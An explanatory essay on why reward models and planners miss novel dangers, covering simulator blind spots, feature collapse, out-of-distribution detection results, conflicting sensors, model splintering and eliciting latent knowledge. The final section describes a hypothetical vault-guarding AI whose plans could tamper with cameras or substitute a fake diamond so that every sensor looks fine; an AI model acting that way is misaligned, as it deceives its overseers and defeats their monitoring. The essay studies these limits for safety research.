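The restriction to fixed categories causes the trouble here, but a planner that works on raw readings can still have too few readings. With the red, green and blue values in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' remark, for example, a linear reward has only three weights with which to match the true reward on four terrains. A constant term would add a fourth weight, but a few more terrains would bring the problem back. With 50 readings there are 50 weights, so some weighted sum gives the average readings of all four terrains the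 right reward, unless those averages happen to be linearly dependent. In the experiment, the long list of readings therefore made the true reward available to the planner and also made it possible for lava to look unfamiliar.

### Blind spots

A planner's features can also lack something because the simulator in which it trained lacked it, as with the self-driving car and the ambulance. To define such blind spots formally, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the mapping from real states to simulator states, written $g$ here, and the policy $\pi_{\text{sim}}$ that the agent learned in the simulator. An oracle, such as a human supervisor or a machine with better sensors, supplies a function $A(s, a)$ that equals 1 if action $a$ is unacceptable in the real state $s$ and 0 otherwise. A simulator state is a blind spot if

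$$\exists\, s_{\text{real}} \;\text{ with }\; g(s_{\text{real}}) = s_{\text{sim}} \;\text{ and }\; A\big(s_{\text{real}},\, \pi_{\text{sim}}(s_{\text{sim}})\big) = 1.$$

The definition concerns actions, so harmless aliasing, such as confusing red dirt with brown dirt, doesn't create a blind spot. The definition also depends on how strict the oracle is. Ramakrishnan and colleagues simulated a strict oracle that accepts only the best action and lenient ones that accept smaller mistakes. For one game, the lenient oracle accepted the mildest 95% of all possible mistakes. An agent with the same features has fewer blind spots under a lenient oracle.

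More training in the simulator cannot remove a blind spot, because the policy gets the same input with and without the ambulance. More training can even make the behaviour worse. One of the paper's two test games is a version of Catcher, in which the player moves a paddle under falling fruit. The agent's features are the positions of the paddle and the fruit. In training, the reward is highest directly under the fruit. In the test version, some of the fruit on the right-hand side of the screen is bad, and being directly under a bad fruit adds −100 to the reward. The agent has no feature for the type of fruit, so the better it has learned the original game, the more reliably it moves directly under the bad fruit.

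The other game is a version of FlappyBird, in which the bird must fly between pairs of pipes. Its features describe the pipes' position and its own height and speed. The training game rewards high flying. In the test version, some pipes are copper and flying high near them has a reward of −100, but the bird has no feature for the material. It scored about −319 when it acted on what it had learned, and about 13 when it asked the oracle for the right action at every step. The size of this gap depends on the penalty the experimenters chose, but a single missing yes-or-no feature was enough to turn a working policy into a very bad one.

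### Would experience of the real world help?

Training on real streets would put ambulances in the agent's data, but the agent would still have no feature to tell those streets apart from others. Suppose one street in a thousand has an ambulance. Driving on gives a reward of −100 there and 0 elsewhere, while pulling over gives −1 when there is no ambulance. Averaged over all streets that look the same to the agent, the reward is −0.1 for driving on and about −1 for pulling over, so the agent should drive on, given what it can detect.

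The spread in rewards doesn't change this decision if the agent penalises only its uncertainty about the average. The rare losses of 100 add noise to the reward, but after a million such streets the standard error of the estimate for driving on is only about 0.003. The agent could instead penalise the variation between individual outcomes, which has a standard deviation of about 3.2. With a multiplier of 1, driving on would then score about −3.3, and the agent would pull over on every street, with or without an ambulance. Neither kind of caution makes the agent pull over only for the ambulance, as the designer wants.

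Ramakrishnan and colleagues similarly criticize earlier research on safe reinforcement learning because many of its methods focus on cautious exploration and don't address an agent whose flawed state representation prevents it from learning calibrated uncertainty estimates. They also distinguish blind spots, which are regions where training doesn't match reality, from the rare events that anomaly detectors look for. A blind spot may be quite common in reality. Ambulances, for example, are novel to the car only because the simulator didn't include them.

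Ramakrishnan and colleagues use feedback from an oracle, which gives the agent evidence that its own features can't provide, to predict where blind spots are likely. Even many reports of acceptable actions don't prove that a simulator state is safe, because each report covers only the real state in which the oracle made it.

### Inferring which features an agent lacks

The definition of a blind spot includes unacceptable actions regardless of cause. The agent may have lacked a feature, or it may have had all the features it needed and made a mistake anyway. The cause matters because a missing feature calls for a new sensor, while an ordinary mistake calls for more practice.

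Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, try to separate these causes by watching an actor, which can be a program or a person. Their Generative Error Model describes the true state as a list of features and the actor's blind spots as a list $b$ of zeros and ones, where a 1 means that the actor cannot observe that feature. The actor fills in each missing feature with an assumption, which gives it an implicit view $s^i$ of the situation. It then takes the best action for that view with probability $1 - \eta$ and a random action with probability $\eta$. From a set $D$ of observed actions $a^i$, an observer computes

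$$P(b, \eta \mid D) \;\propto\; P(b)\,P(\eta)\, \prod_i \sum_{s^i} P(s^i \mid o^i)\; \pi^*(a^i \mid s^i, \eta),$$

where $o^i$ is the true state without the features that $b$ hides, and $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy with the random actions mixed in. A pattern of blind spots becomes likely if the actor's mistakes would have been sensible for someone who couldn't see those features.

They first applied this to a colour-blind agent on a 10 × 10 grid that had to collect green objects and avoid red ones. The agent took every object to be green and acted at random 10% of the time. After 100 observations, the model assigned 70% probability to the correct answer, that the agent could register its distance from the object in both directions but not the object's colour. Its estimate of the noise was much less accurate, with a most likely value of 40% instead of 10%. Including the noise was still useful.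 When the agent acted at random 30% of the time, a version of the model with the noise fixed at 1% attributed the extra mistakes to blind spots that the agent didn't have.

In the other experiment, people in a mock kitchen had two minutes to study a menu of three dishes, then prepared 25 dishes from memory, with a short refresher after every five. The recipes called for salt and sugar, but nothing in the kitchen showed which was which. About 24% of the 2,420 recorded actions were errors, with 7 percentage points from confusing salt and sugar and 17 from other mistakes. The model's most likely answer was exactly the right pair of hidden ingredients about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a random guess. An engineer who relied on that answer alone would still usually be wrong.

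The method has a more basic limitation for a robot that has never met lava. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that the observer knows the complete list of relevant features and the optimal policy, so the model can find a feature that the actor lacks and the observer has, but not one that both lack. They describe this assumption as reasonable for an AI pilot in a simulator, watched by a human who can see everything in it. It fails for a designer who forgot about lava, because lava would be missing from her list too.

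The method also needs observations in which the missing feature matters. If a colour-blind agent takes every object to be green and has met only green objects, it behaves exactly like an agent with full colour vision, so the posterior probability that it is colour-blind would equal the prior. Similarly, the lava weight in inverse reward design stayed at its prior because nothing in training depended on it.

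### Empty slots in later reward design

Later work on risk-averse reward design may not have removed the need for a complete list of features. Liampas says his 2023 method can learn about unknown features that the agent encounters for the first time. In his test, the agent went through six batches of five environments each, with new features in every batch, and received answers to two queries per batch. It reached optimal performance after about 40 Bayesian updates, compared with at most 30 when all the features were available from the start.

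That is a small delay, but each new feature already had a slot, and the reward posterior already included a weight for it. The simulated human who answered the queries also knew the true weights for all the features. The experiment therefore measures how quickly the agent learns the value of something it can already register. The 2026 grid experiment by Bajgar and colleagues makes the same assumption in another form, since the tile of unknown value had its own reward with a deliberately wide prior.

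## Why do learned representations discard the signs of novelty?

A network trained to predict labels or rewards keeps the information that helps with the prediction, and training does not require it to keep anything else. Signs of novelty don't help, because nothing in the training data is novel. In the simple version of Lavaland and in Liampas's tests, a person chose the features. When an engineer trains the feature map instead, the training procedure selects the features using only the training data.

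Such a network passes its input through a series of layers. The numbers in the last layer before the output are the network's learned representation, $z$, which replaces $\phi(s)$. The output is usually a weighted sum of these numbers. Training compares the output with the correct answer and adjusts the weights in every layer to reduce the error.

Suppose a robot's thermometer reports the difference from the usual temperature, and all the training terrain is at that temperature. The reading is then zero throughout training. Let $u$ be the weight connecting the reading to the first layer. Changing $u$ changes no training prediction, so minimizing the training error neither raises nor lowers it. Many training procedures also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, each step multiplies $u$ by 0.99995, so after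 100,000 steps $u$ is 0.7% of its starting value. A temperature difference would then have to be about 150 times as large to have the same effect on $z$ as before training.

In inverse reward design, the training evidence also left the lava weight undetermined, but the planner was cautious because it kept a wide distribution over that weight. An ordinary network's feature map has only one value for each weight, so missing evidence produces no spread. Weight decay removes the thermometer reading from $z$, so a reward posterior built on $z$ never receives the temperature. Without weight decay, $u$ would keep its random starting value and hot lava would still change $z$ somewhat, which is one reason real networks may lose the signs of novelty only partly.

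### A Gaussian process on collapsed features

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens to a Gaussian process's certainty when feature collapse places unfamiliar inputs among familiar ones. A Gaussian process predicts the value of a new input from the values of similar training inputs. It becomes less certain as the input gets further from the training data, so it seems well suited to be a cautious planner's reward model. Distances between raw images mean little, however, so engineers often have a network compute features and measure distances between those instead. This combination is known as deep kernel learning.

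With a single training example, the effect of collapse is easy to calculate. Let $k$ be the similarity between the new input's features and the example's, from 0 for unrelated features to 1 for identical ones. If the spread is 1 before training and the measurement noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the spread afterwards is

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{k^2}{1+\sigma^2}}.$$

For $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, an input whose features are unrelated to those of the training example keeps its spread of 1, while one with identical features has a spread of about 0.1. If the training example shows dirt and the network gives lava the same features, the spread for lava is also about 0.1, however different the two images are.

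The usual training objective for these models encourages collapse. One term measures how well the model fits the data, and another, $\log|K + \sigma^2 I|$, penalises complexity, where $K$ contains the similarities between all pairs of training examples. When the model predicts numbers, the first term is constant by the end of training, so only the penalty can still be reduced. For two examples with similarity $k$, the determinant is $(1+\sigma^2)^2 - k^2$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the penalty is 0.02 if their features are unrelated and −3.9 if they are identical, so the network can lower the penalty by moving examples together.

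The data-fit term limits this, because a network that merged dirt with grass could no longer predict their different rewards. But the network can still merge examples of equal value, and the objective doesn't cover inputs outside the training set. The network can therefore flatten any direction in which only equal-valued examples differ. An unfamiliar input that differs from familiar ones only in such a direction then gets a representation similar to theirs.

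In a two-dimensional demonstration, the training data form two clusters, surrounded by a grid of unrelated points. An unconstrained network squeezes the whole plane onto a line, and a marked point that started well away from both clusters ends up on top of the training data. In another demonstration, the training data form two interlocking crescents, and a Gaussian process on an unconstrained network predicts with certainty even far from them. An ordinary classifier predicts with certainty everywhere except on the boundary between the crescents.

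The main experiment tested whether the uncertainty of a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, could distinguish new CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random novel input as more novel than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One deep kernel method classified 93.6% of the photographs correctly but had an AUROC of 0.498. A second method on the same type of network reached 0.876. With a network that approximately preserves distances between inputs, both methods reached about 0.96.

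This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of preserving distances, because van Amersfoort and colleagues also switched to a different type of network. An ordinary classifier of the new type, with neither the constraint nor a Gaussian process, scored 0.932. The score of 0.498 still clearly shows that a model can do its job well and fail to distinguish a house number from a photograph of a frog. The engineer would not have discovered this by testing the model on more CIFAR-10 photographs, because collapse affects inputs that such a test doesn't contain.

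A model can also become too certain without any collapse. Exact Gaussian processes are slow on large data sets, so some methods replace them with a linear model that has a fixed number of features. In a one-dimensional test with a gap in the training data, such a model was very uncertain inside the gap after 1,000 examples, but after a million it was as certain there as outside the gap. The planner's confidence about the swamp arose in the same way.

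### When all the training data come from one domain

The thermometer represented one fact that never varied in training. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) analysed networks trained on inputs from a single domain, such as X-rays or satellite photographs. They proved that, under certain conditions, the best representation for the task carries no information about the domain.

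The proof uses mutual information, $I(a;b)$, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero if they are independent. Yang and colleagues divide an input $x$ into class features $x_y$, which determine the label $y$, and domain features $x_d$, which determine the domain. On slides of colon tissue, $x_y$ might be the shape of the cells and $x_d$ the look of a stained slide under a microscope. The theorem assumes that $x_d$ and $x_y$ are independent and that all training inputs have the same domain. It also assumes that $z$ is sufficient, meaning that it keeps everything the input reveals about the label, and that training compresses the input fully by minimising

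$$\mathcal{L} = I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y).$$

The first term is the amount of information that $z$ keeps about the input, the second is the amount it keeps about the label, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The conclusion is that $I(x_d; z) = 0$.

Every sufficient $z$ keeps the same amount of information about the label, so the second term is the same for all of them. Because the input determines $z$ exactly, the first term equals the total information in $z$. The best representation is therefore the one with the least information that still determines the label. A $z$ based only on domain features could not predict the label, and a $z$ based on both kinds of feature would store bits that don't help predict it. For example, with two equally likely diagnoses, the label takes one bit. A representation that also records whether the slide has a light or a dark stain takes two bits and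 predicts the diagnosis no better, so dropping the stain improves the objective.

The assumptions hold only approximately in practice. If one diagnosis is more common on dark slides, even a $z$ that contains only the diagnosis carries some information about the stain. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks may not compress fully, because they have many more weights than they need and training may do little to constrain them.

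The theorem also describes $z$ only on the training distribution. Suppose one of the numbers in $z$ is 0 for every tissue slide and 1 for a handwritten digit. It never varies in training, so it adds no information to $z$, and a network with this number minimises the objective just as well as one without it. Yang and colleagues therefore overstate the result for inputs from outside the domain when they call the loss of domain information inevitable. The objective allows a representation that reacts to digits, but doesn't reward it.

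This argument also explains why standard tests of novelty detection missed the problem. Large datasets such as ImageNet contain animals, vehicles, buildings and food, so a network must distinguish these broad kinds of picture to choose the right label. Very little information therefore identifies the domain without also helping to choose the label.

### How much domain information is lost?

For partial compression, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates missing information to errors. Suppose a test set is half familiar and half novel, and a detector has to tell which is which using only $z$. If $d$ is the true answer and $P_e$ the detector's error rate, the inequality becomes

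$$H_b(P_e) \;\ge\; 1 - I(d; z),$$

where $H_b(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability $p$. With no information about the domain, the error rate is 50%. If $z$ contains 0.1 bits, no detector can have an error rate below about 32%, and with 0.5 bits the limit is about 11%. A small remnant of domain information is therefore not enough for a reliable alarm.

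Yang and colleagues tested this on 11 image collections, each from a single domain. They measured FPR@95, the share of novel inputs that a detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Lower is better, and random guessing scores 95%. They report in the abstract that models trained on medical images have an FPR@95 of 53% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In their detailed results, however, 53.0% is the average over eight outside collections for a network trained on colon tissue, with its highest class probability as the measure of familiarity. That network's FPR@95 is 38.2% on MNIST, 3.3% on chest X-rays and 96.1% on close-ups of textures.

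Even 38.2% is a bad result for digits, which look nothing like colon tissue. But the network still held some of the relevant information. Another detector on the same network used Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the average features of the nearest class, relative to how much the features normally vary. Its average FPR@95 over the eight collections was 12.5%. By Fano's inequality, achieving this on a test split evenly between familiar and unfamiliar domains requires features with at least about 0.57 bits of information about the domain, whereas the result from class probabilities requires only 0.13. Most of what the first detector missed was therefore still in the network's features. Yang and colleagues also note that their experiments don't prove a complete loss, since a detector may make poor use of the information it has.

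Stronger evidence comes from comparing the same kind of network before and after training on labels. DINOv2 is an image network that learned from a very broad range of unlabelled pictures. Yang and colleagues used its original features to measure how close each test image was to its nearest neighbours among the training images. Averaged over ten of the collections, this detector accepted only 0.9% of images from outside the domain. After they trained the network further on each collection's labels, the same type of detector accepted 25.4%. On new classes from within the domain, however, its FPR@95 improved from 79.7% to 61.9%. The network had become more sensitive to the distinctions it was learning and less sensitive to the domain.

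Yang and colleagues trained a network on satellite photographs of some types of land use, then used its class probabilities to detect both land types held back from training and pictures of digits, street numbers and X-rays. The network accepted as familiar 41.3% of the photographs of held-back land types and 49.8% of the other pictures. Oddly, it was slightly better at detecting unfamiliar landscapes than pictures that were not from satellites.

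### Dogs with the features of cats

A new object can also go unnoticed when it belongs to the same domain as the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning features that separate cats from dogs. It treated dogs as the terrain classifier in Lavaland treated lava, even though nobody had designed the network's features.

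The overlap can occur without any resemblance that a person would notice. In another test, a smaller network learned to distinguish cars from trucks, then classified many dogs as trucks with about as much confidence as it had for real trucks. Whatever it used to separate trucks from cars was also present in the dogs.

Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem lies in the features. They collected the features that four ImageNet-trained networks produced for familiar and novel images, then trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate the two sets. Unlike a real detector, the oracle was trained on examples of the novel images, but it still made mistakes on images it hadn't been trained on. Li and colleagues regard the remaining error as a floor for every detector that uses these features. This floor is only an estimate, because a nonlinear classifier might find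 differences that a linear one can't. The oracle's errors therefore don't prove that the features of familiar and novel images are identical.

Ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle, partly because they had no information about which features to use. When Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis detector to the most useful directions in feature space, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the novel images to find those directions, and directions that helped with one collection of novel images made detection worse on others. An engineer with no examples of lava therefore cannot find the right directions in advance, even if the features contain some sign of it.

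Detectors that rely on the network's confidence have an additional problem, because confidence depends on which known label fits best. An ImageNet picture with several objects may leave the network unsure even though it comes from the training distribution. When Li and colleagues compared such pictures with novel ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Conversely, a novel image may fit one of the labels very well. Li and colleagues tried four confidence scores on 14 networks and three collections of novel images, and each score had an average FPR@95 above 60%. On photographs of striped patterns, the scores performed at about chance.

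The same thing happened with text. Li and colleagues tested a language model that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy on familiar material was 0.963. They then gave it sentence pairs from two other collections, one based on image captions and the other on questions about Wikipedia articles. FPR@95 was between 0.950 and 0.957 for the captions, which is no better than guessing. For the Wikipedia questions, they report a figure above 0.92 in the text, but their detailed results range from 0.826 to 0.884.

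Some of these confident answers may be right. The caption collection uses the same three labels as the training data, so a model that has learned the task should answer many of its questions correctly. A caption, like red dirt, can be new in a way that doesn't matter. For the dogs, though, none of the network's labels was correct.

Larger networks discard fewer signs of novelty, but the improvement with size is slow. Li and colleagues compared how well twelve networks separated ImageNet pictures from pictures of classes that ImageNet's standard version leaves out. The FPR@95 based on class probabilities was 0.83 for the smallest network and 0.56 for the largest, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data. With the largest network's features, even the oracle had an error of more than 5%. Detection improved abruptly in networks that had first trained on a larger version of ImageNet,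 but that version includes the supposedly novel classes. A broader training set can therefore improve a detector's results just because fewer of the test classes are new to it.

### Detecting what is missing

Despite these failures, detectors based on classifiers often do better than chance, so something in $z$ usually changes when an object is new. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that successful detectors respond mainly to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

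They studied detectors that use the highest class score. The score for class $k$ is

$$\ell_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, z_j,$$

where $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ and $w_{kj}$ is its weight for that class. If even the highest score is low, the detector reports a novel object. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. Images of known classes activated about ten features above a threshold of 1, compared with about six for novel classes. A new object typically has only some of the features that the network has learned to look for, so its score is lower.

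Dietterich and Guyer used blurring to test whether the missing features belong to the object. They trained a network on eight kinds of objects, including birds, boats and dogs, and held back seven others, including cats and cars. They then copied each photograph of a known object, blurring the object heavily and leaving the background sharp. A feature whose activation changed had to depend at least partly on the object. They called it a presence feature if blurring lowered its activation and an absence feature if blurring raised it.

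They then used these categories to explain the scores of 857 photographs of novel objects. For the photograph that looked most novel to the detector, the highest class score was about 7.5 points below the average for known objects of that class. Presence features with positive weights, which normally count in favour of the class, accounted for 6.2 of those points. Absence features with negative weights accounted for another 1.1, and all other object features for about 0.2. Over the whole set, the presence features with positive weights explained nearly all the variation in how novel the photographs looked.

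At the other end of the ranking, the effect reversed. The novel photographs that looked least novel activated the positive presence features more strongly than the average photograph of the known class did. The detector therefore rated them as more typical of the class than an average member. The overall AUROC was 0.67, so such cases were not rare.

A detector that responds to missing features also raises false alarms when something hides a familiar object. When Dietterich and Guyer compared blurred known objects with sharp novel ones, the AUROC fell to 0.54. A planner using such a detector could avoid a familiar path because it lies in shadow, yet still miss a new danger in full view.

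The hypothesis predicts which novelties go unnoticed. If something new changes a familiar scene's features $z$ by $\Delta z$, the class score changes by $w_k \cdot \Delta z$. If no feature responds to the new thing, $\Delta z$ is zero and the score stays the same. If the new thing activates features that count in favour of the class, the score rises and the scene looks even more familiar. The alarm can go off only if the new thing lowers the score by covering, replacing or suppressing some of the familiar features.

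The novelties that go undetected are therefore those that keep the familiar features and add something. A dirt track with a thin wire stretched across it still has all the features of a dirt track. Suppose a detector counts strongly active features and raises an alarm when there are fewer than eight. A typical novel object activates six, so it triggers the alarm on its own but not beside a familiar object that activates ten. Dietterich and Guyer predict this failure for any photograph that contains both a familiar and a novel object. They also expect that an attacker could easily hide a novel object by adjusting the image until some class score is high.

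In their test with six known and four novel CIFAR-10 classes, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.597, while the highest class score reached 0.883. Part of the failure in the dog experiment may therefore have come from the detector, although the overlap between dog and cat features suggests that another detector would also have done poorly. In Yang and colleagues' tests with images from outside the domain, by contrast, Mahalanobis distance clearly beat class probabilities. The best detector depends on the kind of novelty it has to find, which the engineer doesn't know in advance.

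Dietterich and Guyer found further evidence that the training task affects which signs of novelty a network keeps. They took ten classes from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, as known and another ten as novel. When they trained a network on only the ten known classes and used its highest class score to detect novelty, the AUROC was 0.757. When they trained a network on the 80 remaining classes as well, but still used the highest score among the ten known classes, the AUROC rose to 0.886. The second network had to distinguish more classes, so it developed more specialised features, and novel objects were less likely to match all the features of a known class.

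### From classifiers to reward models

Most of the experiments above tested classifiers, and none tested a reward model or a planner. The closest evidence for models that predict numbers comes from Thakur and colleagues, who found that Bayesian linear models on conventionally trained features were overconfident.

Networks that predict rewards also face pressure to discard information. Van Amersfoort and colleagues' argument about the complexity penalty applies to models that predict numbers, and Yang and colleagues note that $y$ can stand for any objective. Predicting a reward may even require fewer distinctions than predicting a label. If dirt, gravel, grass and mud are equally common, naming the terrain takes two bits. If dirt and gravel are both worth −1, and grass and mud are both worth −3, predicting the reward takes only one bit. A network trained on these rewards can merge dirt with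 gravel and grass with mud, which leaves fewer features in which lava could look unusual.

In reward models for language, a property shared by both answers in every training pair keeps a high reward spread as long as the embedding is fixed. If training also changes the embedding, it does not require the network to preserve that property, and the spread can disappear if the property is lost. Developers generally start from a network pretrained on a broad range of text. The DINOv2 results suggest that such a network starts with plenty of information about unfamiliar domains and may lose some of it during further training, especially if the preference data are narrow.

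The detectors carry over less well to reward models, which have no class probabilities. A low reward can't serve as the same warning of novelty as a low class score, because it may simply mean that something is bad. Missing features can even make a cautious planner more confident. Dietterich and Guyer cite two earlier studies in which the vector $z$ was much shorter for novel objects than for known ones. If the reward is linear with no constant term, both the reward $w \cdot z$ and the spread $\sqrt{z^\top \Sigma z}$ shrink in proportion to the length of $z$.

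Suppose a learned reward model values dirt at −1 with a spread of 0.1, and lava activates each of dirt's features at 60% of their usual strength. The model then values lava at −0.6 with a spread of 0.06. A risk-averse planner would prefer lava to dirt at every level of caution, because lava has a higher mean and a lower spread. Real novel inputs also change the direction of the feature vector $z$, and the spread can rise if $z$ moves toward features whose weights training left uncertain.

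## What if the features still register but no longer mean the same thing?

A feature can reach the planner intact and still mislead it if the feature's connection to value has changed. Whether the planner then becomes cautious depends on its other features. If several features identified the target together in training and now contradict one another, the posterior samples disagree and the reward spread rises. If they all change meaning together, the spread stays low.

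### Two sensors that contradict each other

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a contradiction of this kind in a version of Lavaland with two terrain sensors, here called A and B. Each sensor supplies three indicators, for grass, dirt and the target, so every cell has six features. In training, both sensors always identify the terrain correctly. On the test maps, sensor A reads lava as grass and sensor B reads it as the target.

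A proxy reward that relies on sensor B gives lava the value of the target, so a literal planner may drive to the lava if it is closer than the target. Under inverse reward design, a reward that relies on sensor A is just as probable, because it would have led to the same behaviour in training. Some posterior samples therefore give lava the value of grass. In the experiment, the cautious planner went onto the lava less often than the literal one and preferred targets on which both sensors agreed.

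The size of the spread is easy to work out. Let $a_c$ and $b_c$ be the weights on the two sensors' indicators for terrain $c$. In training, a cell of that terrain is always worth $a_c + b_c$, so the evidence can settle the sum but not how it divides between the sensors. Lava is worth

$$a_{\text{grass}} + b_{\text{target}},$$

which takes one part from each of two settled sums. Suppose training has established that the target is worth 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2, and that each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The lava then has a mean value of 0.4, halfway between grass and target, and a spread of exactly $\sigma$. An averaging planner prefers it to dirt. Under the penalty rule, with $\sigma = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, it scores −0.6, below even grass.

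This caution also depends on the prior. If the engineer assumes the two sensors are nearly interchangeable, she may give their weights for the same terrain a correlation of $\rho$. This shrinks the spread to $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which is only $0.1\sigma$ when $\rho = 0.99$. The lava then scores 0.3 with the same $\lambda$, and the planner prefers it to dirt even though the sensor readings still conflict.

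### Two sensors that are wrong together

If the only change to the experiment is that both sensors read lava as the target, every posterior sample gives the lava a value of $a_{\text{target}} + b_{\text{target}} = 1$. The spread is zero, so at any level of risk aversion the planner heads for the lava whenever it is closer than the real target. This is a case of aliasing, because the lava has exactly the same features as the target.

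More sensors help only if at least one of them contradicts the others. With the same independent priors and $n$ sensors, of which $k$ read the lava as the target and the rest read it as grass, the spread is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2k(n-k)}{n}}.$$

If nine out of ten sensors read "target", the spread is $1.34\sigma$, which can be enough to keep the robot away. If all ten read "target", the spread is zero. The planner is therefore cautious only when features that used to agree now disagree.

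Such a disagreement doesn't always mean danger. If dust on sensor A makes it read a real target as grass, the target has the same six features as the lava in the original experiment, so the cautious planner avoids it too.

### Model splintering

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a more general form of this problem, which he calls model splintering. A concept that works as a single idea in one setting no longer does in another, because the features it groups have stopped occurring together. One of his examples is honour, a word that has covered reputation, chastity, personal integrity and the duty of revenge. People in an honour culture may well have thought of these as one thing.

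In his formal account, a model consists of a set of features, the environments in which the model is valid, and probabilities that connect some features with others. A refinement is a better model that covers at least the same environments, often with additional features. Let $q$ translate a situation in the refined model back into the old one, for example by dropping the new features. A reward function $R^*$ on the refined model is a refactoring of the old reward $R$ if

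$$R^*(e) = R(q(e))$$

for every situation $e$ that the old model covered. The reward splinters if it has several natural refactorings that disagree about the new situations.

Armstrong illustrates this with a machine that sorts two kinds of object. "Rubes" are red, smooth cubes that stay dark, while "bleggs" are blue, furred eggs that glow. Suppose the machine's reward counts the rubes. In training, it could do this by counting red objects, smooth objects, cubes or dark objects, or by using any weighted mixture

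$$\alpha\,\text{red} + \beta\,\text{smooth} + \gamma\,\text{cube} + \delta\,\text{dark}, \qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma+\delta = 1.$$

Each mixture gives a rube 1 and a blegg 0. Then a red, dark, furry cube arrives. It scores $1 - \beta$, so the mixtures disagree about it. If the machine considers only the four pure rules and finds them equally likely, the mean is 0.75 and the spread is 0.43. The machine can detect from this spread that features which used to occur together no longer do, so a cautious machine can put the object aside or ask a person about it. Armstrong recommends becoming more conservative in such cases and notes that this closely resembles inverse reward design.

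In training, all rubes contain palladium and all bleggs contain vanadium. Suppose the factory wants the palladium, and a new supplier delivers red, smooth, dark cubes filled with vanadium. A machine that registers only the four outward features gives each cube a score of 1 under every mixture, so the spread is zero even though the cube's true value is 0. Here too, properties that went together in training no longer do, but none of the machine's features registers the change.

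Armstrong's proposal can detect the vanadium cubes, but only if the machine later acquires a feature for the contents, say from an X-ray scanner. "Count red objects" and "count objects with palladium" both fit the training data but give different results for the new cubes. Splintering can therefore reveal a difference that neither the machine nor its designer noticed during training.

The machine also has to compare the refined model with the original training environment. Suppose it moves from training to a larger factory where colour and shape vary independently, but it still registers only colour. Its reward there can only be a count of red objects. If it later acquires a shape sensor and starts from this reward, it finds nothing ambiguous about a red egg. But red objects in the original training data were always cubes, so the designer might have wanted red objects or cubes. A planner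 that treats its earlier rewards as settled can therefore lose its uncertainty without receiving any evidence about what the designer wants.

A planner that reacted whenever any features that coincided in training separated would be far too cautious. Armstrong considers a self-driving taxi that learns from journeys in which every passenger arrives alive and every taxi is yellow. The demonstrations provide no reason to care more about survival than about yellow paint. With equally wide priors on how much each matters, the planner would avoid a red taxi as firmly as a passenger's death. Endless contrived features, such as "count red objects except this one", also fit the training data but give different answers for an ordinary rube (a red cube). Armstrong excludes these by admitting only natural refactorings, which he defines partly by their simplicity, but he leaves open how to measure simplicity.

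### When the observations are identical

The vanadium cubes would look different under a scanner, but in the limiting case every sensor gives the same readings for the safe situation and the dangerous one. The best-known example comes from the Alignment Research Center, which works on aligning AI with human intentions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault with a diamond, a camera and machinery for stopping thieves. An AI system operates the machinery. Its predictor takes the camera's recording so far and a proposed series of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. The system then searches for actions whose forecast looks good to human evaluators. But a forecast can show the diamond on its pedestal because the diamond will be there, or because someone will have replaced it with a fake or tampered with the camera.

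Let $o$ be everything the sensors record, and suppose it is the same whether the diamond is safe or stolen. Then any function $h(o)$, including the reward spread, has the same value in both cases, so no later processing can tell them apart, as with the robot that has only lidar. Making the processing random doesn't help, because the alarm would still be equally likely in both cases.

If the recordings differ slightly on average, an alarm can do slightly better than chance. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between recordings from safe nights and those from nights with a theft, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. The probability that an alarm goes off is then at most $\delta$ higher on a night with a theft than on a safe night. With $\delta = 0.05$, an alarm that goes off on 1% of safe nights goes off on at most 6% of nights with a theft.

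A probability distribution over the hidden facts has the same limit. If a recording is equally probable with and without a theft, Bayes' rule leaves the odds of theft unchanged. The owner could respond to those odds by sending a guard every night, but the recording gives her no reason to choose the night of a theft over any other.

Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are worth adding, but they don't want to rely on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might deceive all the sensors, and they consider it unstable for people to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI system. In the lava example, a new camera helps only if its readings conflict with those of the existing sensors.

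Memory can help in the same way. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) gives the example of a weather station whose wind gauge jams and then always shows "no wind". A system that learns of the fault should ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements. A single reading can't reveal the fault, because a working gauge also shows "no wind" on a calm day. A month of such readings would be suspicious, but a system would need a record of them to notice.

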